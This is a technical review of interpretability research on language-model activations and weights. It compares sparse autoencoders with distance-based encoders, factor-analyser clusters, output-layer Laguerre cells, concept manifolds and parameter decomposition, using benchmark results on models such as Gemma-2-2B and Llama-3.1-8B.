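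Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters in two dimensions. They scored entries by F1, which is 1 when an entry fires on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 for a cluster that a line could separate from the others, but never got above 0.5 for a cluster that no line could separate. An entry scores 0.5 if, for example, it fires on every example of its concept and on twice as many other examples. In another test, the concepts varied along 6 to 126 dimensions, and TopK SAEs explained 80% of a concept's variation only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions.

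They then built an encoder that uses distance. It has a list of prototype points wᵢ, and the strengths of its entries are

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

where λ sets how quickly strength falls with distance. Sparsemax turns a list of numbers into weights that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 1.5 and 4, and λ is 1, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A prototype at the origin can now have the middle cluster to itself. This encoder scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. It also had entries that matched parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

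A distance-based encoder can build a range of validity into a dictionary, which Black and colleagues had found missing from the direction view. An ordinary SAE entry that switches on at strength 1 is still on at strength 100, while a distance-based entry switches off once other prototypes are close enough relative to its own.

The evidence that language models need a region-based SAE is weak, though. Hindupur and colleagues used artificial data, a two-layer transformer and a vision model, and they considered only mutually exclusive concepts, such as types of object in a picture. Regions handle these concepts easily but work less well when concepts combine. The boundaries also come from the SAE's training, not from the network's units, so changing all the later layers while keeping the activations the same would leave the partition unchanged.

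### Clusters with directions inside them

The clusters of 2022 allowed one active entry per activation, so they could not split "a duck on water in sunshine" into its parts. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, dealt with this by giving each cluster its own small set of directions. They used a statistical model from the 1990s, the mixture of factor analysers, which describes an activation as

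x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here k is the cluster and μₖ is its centre. The columns of Wₖ are the main directions along which activations in that cluster vary, and z gives the amount of each. One cluster in Llama-3.1-8B centres on the word "National". Pushing the model towards the cluster's centre makes words such as "Association" and "Museum" more likely. Pushing it along one of the cluster's directions does the same for "League" and "Hockey", and another direction does so for "Commission" and "Congress".

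Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 of these mixtures to the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, at two layers in each, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters. Each cluster had a centre and ten directions, so the largest mixtures contain roughly 350,000 vectors. The researchers set the starting centres with k-means clustering, then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions and noise to make 100 million activations as probable as possible. The largest mixtures had about 3,000 activations per cluster, far more than each polytope had in McCann's model.

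A concept often spanned more than one cluster. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate clusters within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Of 670 clusters, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. This resembles Black and colleagues' idea that meaning belongs to groups of nearby regions, although the regions here are far larger than polytopes.

Shafran and colleagues compared the readability of the mixtures and SAEs by splitting activations into parts and adding up the lengths of the parts that made sense in context. These parts made up 96% of the total length for the mixtures and 29% for the SAEs.

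The size of that gap means little because the two methods were tested differently. People judged whether the mixtures' local parts grouped similar examples, while a language model judged the SAEs' parts from Neuronpedia's descriptions, which are unreliable.

The localisation tests are more informative. Their benchmark requires a method to find the part of an activation that holds some fact, such as which continent a place is on, and change the model's answer by intervening on that part. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DBM (desiderata-based masking) and DAS (distributed alignment search) both learn from labelled examples. DBM learns which entries of a given list to use, and DAS learns a single linear subspace for all inputs.

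| Model | Fact | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Position of the right answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
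| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Position of the right answer | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the SAEs in every comparison. Part of this advantage may come from the data, since Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixtures to the benchmark's own training examples and took the SAE scores from earlier work. DAS, which uses the same directions everywhere in the space, won six of the eight comparisons.

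On Gemma, the cluster centres alone did as well as the full mixture on the three facts about places. Using only the centres cut accuracy from 80% to 39% for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. So some information depends on which region an activation is in, and some on where it lies within the region.

For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way to a cluster's centre, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμₖ. With α between 0 and 1, the vector can't overshoot the centre, whereas adding a direction can move it any distance. On *AxBench*'s ratings for concept and fluency, the centres' median score was roughly double that of SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, with one layer as an exception. This fits the claim that directions have a limited range. But at α = 1 the vector is the same for every prompt, so this method, too,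 loses more of the rest of the activation as the push gets stronger. ReFT-r1 and prompting did better than the centres.

These regions are not polytopes. The mixture finds where activations are dense, its clusters usually have curved boundaries, and an activation can belong partly to several clusters. Its training does not use information about which units are on or the weights in later layers.

### A cell for every token

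Ma and Wolfinger object to regions of this kind. A region found by clustering, they write, remains "an empirically defined cluster of activations" with no exact geometry. Their own regions come from the output layer, which gives token j the score Wⱼ·h + bⱼ for a final vector h. One line of algebra turns the scores into distances:

‖h − Wⱼ/2‖² − (bⱼ + ‖Wⱼ‖²/4) = ‖h‖² − (Wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

Since ‖h‖² is the same for every token, the token with the highest score has the smallest value on the left. The output layer therefore divides the space into a power diagram, like the one that attention keys produce, with centres Wⱼ/2 and weights bⱼ + ‖Wⱼ‖²/4. Token j's cell is convex because it is the intersection of the half-spaces where j scores higher than each other token. Ma and Wolfinger call these Laguerre cells and treat each one as a concept.

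They used the weights to look for hierarchies such as "animal" above "dog". Their domination score for two tokens is the first cell's weight minus both the second cell's weight and the squared distance between the centres. This equals the margin by which the first token outscores the second at the second token's centre. Cells never overlap, so a positive score can't mean that one cell contains the other. On Phi-2, the score identified members of four categories with 59% to 88% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the range was 45% to 92%.

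They also compared ways of representing a concept by testing how well a linear probe could separate categories such as animals and plants. Laguerre cells had an error rate of 11.1% on Phi-2, against 12.1% for the best alternative, but 10.8% on Gemma-2-2B, against 8.7% for that alternative. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

Ma and Wolfinger's method of reading a vector partway through the model gave clearer results. They wrote prompts about a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asked which city the Louvre is in. The models usually named one of the two irrelevant cities. Reading the vector at layer 20 instead recovered the correct city between 6% and 61% of the time across four models and three sets of prompts, while the models' ordinary answers were right at most 19% of the time. Their method beat two older readout methods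 in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other.

So the model can hold the right answer partway through and then lose it. The finding is useful, but Ma and Wolfinger have not yet used the cells to steer a model.

The cells have exact boundaries that come from the network's own weights, but hidden units need not switch there. Ma and Wolfinger also note that most current language models leave out the output bias. Multiplying the final vector h by a positive number then multiplies every score by the same number, so only the direction of h decides the token, and every cell is a cone. The cells also define "concept" narrowly, as what the model is about to write. Deception and the past tense have no cell of their own, though one could try to assemble them from many tokens.

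### Concepts that lie on curves

A direction with a strength is an awkward way to represent a day of the week, because a day isn't something a sentence can have more or less of. Language models seem to arrange the days in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar curved arrangements for temperatures, years, ages and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. It calls them manifolds, meaning smooth curves or surfaces with few dimensions inside a space with many. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly.

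In this model, an activation is a sum of points, one from each manifold in use. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual sum of feature directions. The model keeps addition as a rule for combining concepts, which polytopes lacked. For example, a point on the circle of days can be added to a point on the curve of temperatures.

Steering with one direction can go wrong here. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Adding Wednesday's vector to Monday's gives a vector that points exactly at Tuesday, with a length of about 1.25 instead of 1. Adding twice Wednesday's vector to Monday's gives one that points between Tuesday and Wednesday, with a length of about 2. Getting from Monday to Wednesday requires moving around the circle, or subtracting Monday's vector before adding Wednesday's.

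Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026), a plainer account of the same research from the company where much of it took place, describes three ways in which an SAE can cover a curve:

- In compact capture, a few directions serve as coordinate axes for the whole curve, and the same ones are active at every point.
- In shattering, each direction covers its own stretch, such as one for each day.
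- In dilution, many directions cover overlapping stretches, with no small group that accounts for the whole.

Bhalla and colleagues produced all three in artificial data by changing how many entries could be active at once. They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added entries, even when there were many more entries than dimensions in the manifold. Among the entries for calendar years, some fired on years with the same final digit in every decade, and others fired on years in a particular decade. A person reading those entries one at a time would probably not guess that they describe one line of dates.

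To find which entries belong together, Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each entry was on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often entry i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two entries tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to, after accounting for all the other entries. Negative couplings are useful too, because entries that shatter a curve almost never fire together. Grouping entries by strong couplings recovered the curves for temperature and colour, and found another for the uncertainty of a scientific measurement. Similarity between the entries' directions did not separate the groups, although that comparison used only nine entries from three manifolds.

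Like Sharkey's earlier plan to look for patterns in spline codes, this method ignores strengths and studies which things are on together, but it uses the on/off states of the SAE's entries instead of the network's units. Bhalla and colleagues call the grouping a workaround because entries with mixed meanings blur the groups. Goodfire still considers directions useful as long as people remember their limits.

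Curves support part of the polytope critique by showing that length along a direction doesn't always measure the strength of a concept, and that an SAE entry may describe only one part of a larger structure. They give less support to the claim that researchers need different directions in different places. A circle fits inside a plane, and the same two axes describe every point on it. This example contradicts the assumption that one concept needs only one direction. Bhalla and colleagues mention the polytope paper in an appendix, among works that list regions to extract exact rules, which is not quite what Black and colleagues did.

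### Taking the weights apart

Sharkey's own answer was to stop decomposing activations. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey argued that research on feature directions had built up too many anomalies, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for results that a scientific framework can't explain. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries missed features, and larger ones might split a feature such as "dog" into several breeds. The approach also didn't explain why features were arranged geometrically as they were, and it had no consistent way to describe a feature spread over several layers or attention heads.

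Unlike the 2022 list, this one doesn't mention scaling or polytopes, and most of it concerns what researchers mean by a feature. One idea that carries over is Sharkey's suggestion that features lie where they do because later parts of the network have to process activations in those regions in particular ways. On this view, the network's computations, or mechanisms, are defined first, and a feature is whatever property of the input activates one.

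Parameter decomposition looks for these mechanisms in the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements for the pieces. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple. Suppose a matrix turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₂). Here are two ways to split it:

- One piece copies x₁ to the first output, and another copies x₂ to both outputs.
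- One piece sends x₁ + x₂ to the first output, and another sends x₂ to the second.

Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If x₁ and x₂ are never active together, the first pair needs only one piece on any input, while the second needs both pieces whenever x₂ is active. The method would therefore produce the first pair. The second pair splits the matrix by output unit, as a spline code does.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the earliest version of the method, in which each component was a full set of weights for the network. A thousand components of a model with 67 million weights would therefore require 67 billion numbers. Later versions use rank-one pieces, which read along one direction and write along another. A rank-one piece of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix requires 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

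*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a whole language model for the first time. Dan Braun and a co-author, Sharkey, also worked on the polytope paper. A trained function predicts which pieces matter on each input, and the model has to give the same output when the researchers remove any of the others, fully or partly. Removing them all at once could hide errors. If two supposedly unimportant pieces add 1 and −1 to the same number, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one causes an error. Earlier work tested random combinations, while Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combination that changes the output most. They report in a forum post that this made an important difference to which pieces turned out to matter.

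Bushnaq and colleagues divided the model, which had four layers and 67 million weights, into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use. Compared with transcoders, the pieces gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active components, were about as easy to interpret, and split less. They also worked for attention, which has been hard for dictionary methods. One pair of pieces, spread over several heads, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". As a demonstration, the researchers rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

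Parameter decomposition makes more use of the network's own nonlinearities than the other methods here. It runs the original network with some of its weights removed, whereas a transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a different function. If a ReLU unit stays off, the weights that feed it have no effect, so the method can drop them on that input. Polytopes also result from units being on or off, but a spline code records every unit that switches, while parameter decomposition keeps only what affects the output and can group weights across units. It describes which parts of the network are in use and doesn't divide activation space into regions.

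Scale is still the main difficulty. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B into pieces, training on 2 billion tokens for each. They then gave a language model five examples, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, the method of Bushnaq and colleagues scored 0.20, which is chance, and the new method scored 0.62. Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, so the older one might score higher with better tuning. As of late 2026, the largest language model that researchers have decomposed in full has 67 million weights. In models with billions of weights, they have decomposed only single matrices.

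The new method reached that size partly by using feature directions again. It trains something very like an SAE at the same time and switches each piece of the matrix on only when a matching feature is active. It also drops the ablation tests, and its training doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights. Sharkey had relied on that requirement to ensure that no mechanism was missed, though it was not a very strong guarantee, because one large leftover piece that nobody understands would satisfy it.

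### Local descriptions without polytopes

These methods support some of the critique of feature directions but give very little support to polytopes as the unit of analysis. The cluster centres and the curves both show that position in activation space carries information that a list of separate directions handles badly. Black and colleagues were also right that activations alone leave out what the network does with them, which is the reason for studying weights. But the strongest results in favour of regions are comparisons with SAEs. Regions usually do worse than directions or subspaces learned from labelled examples, so much of the apparent weakness of directions may come from failing to find the right ones.

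Of these methods, only parameter decomposition depends on the switching of hidden units that defines polytopes, and there the switching helps to decide which weights matter but does not mark a boundary between meanings. The clusters and curves come from the distribution of activations, and the Laguerre cells come from the output weights. Shafran and colleagues did not compare their clusters with polytopes, which they could have done by grouping activations by spline code, steering towards the average of each group and scoring the results on the same benchmarks. Without that comparison, it is unknown whether the network's own boundaries would make better clusters than k-means does.
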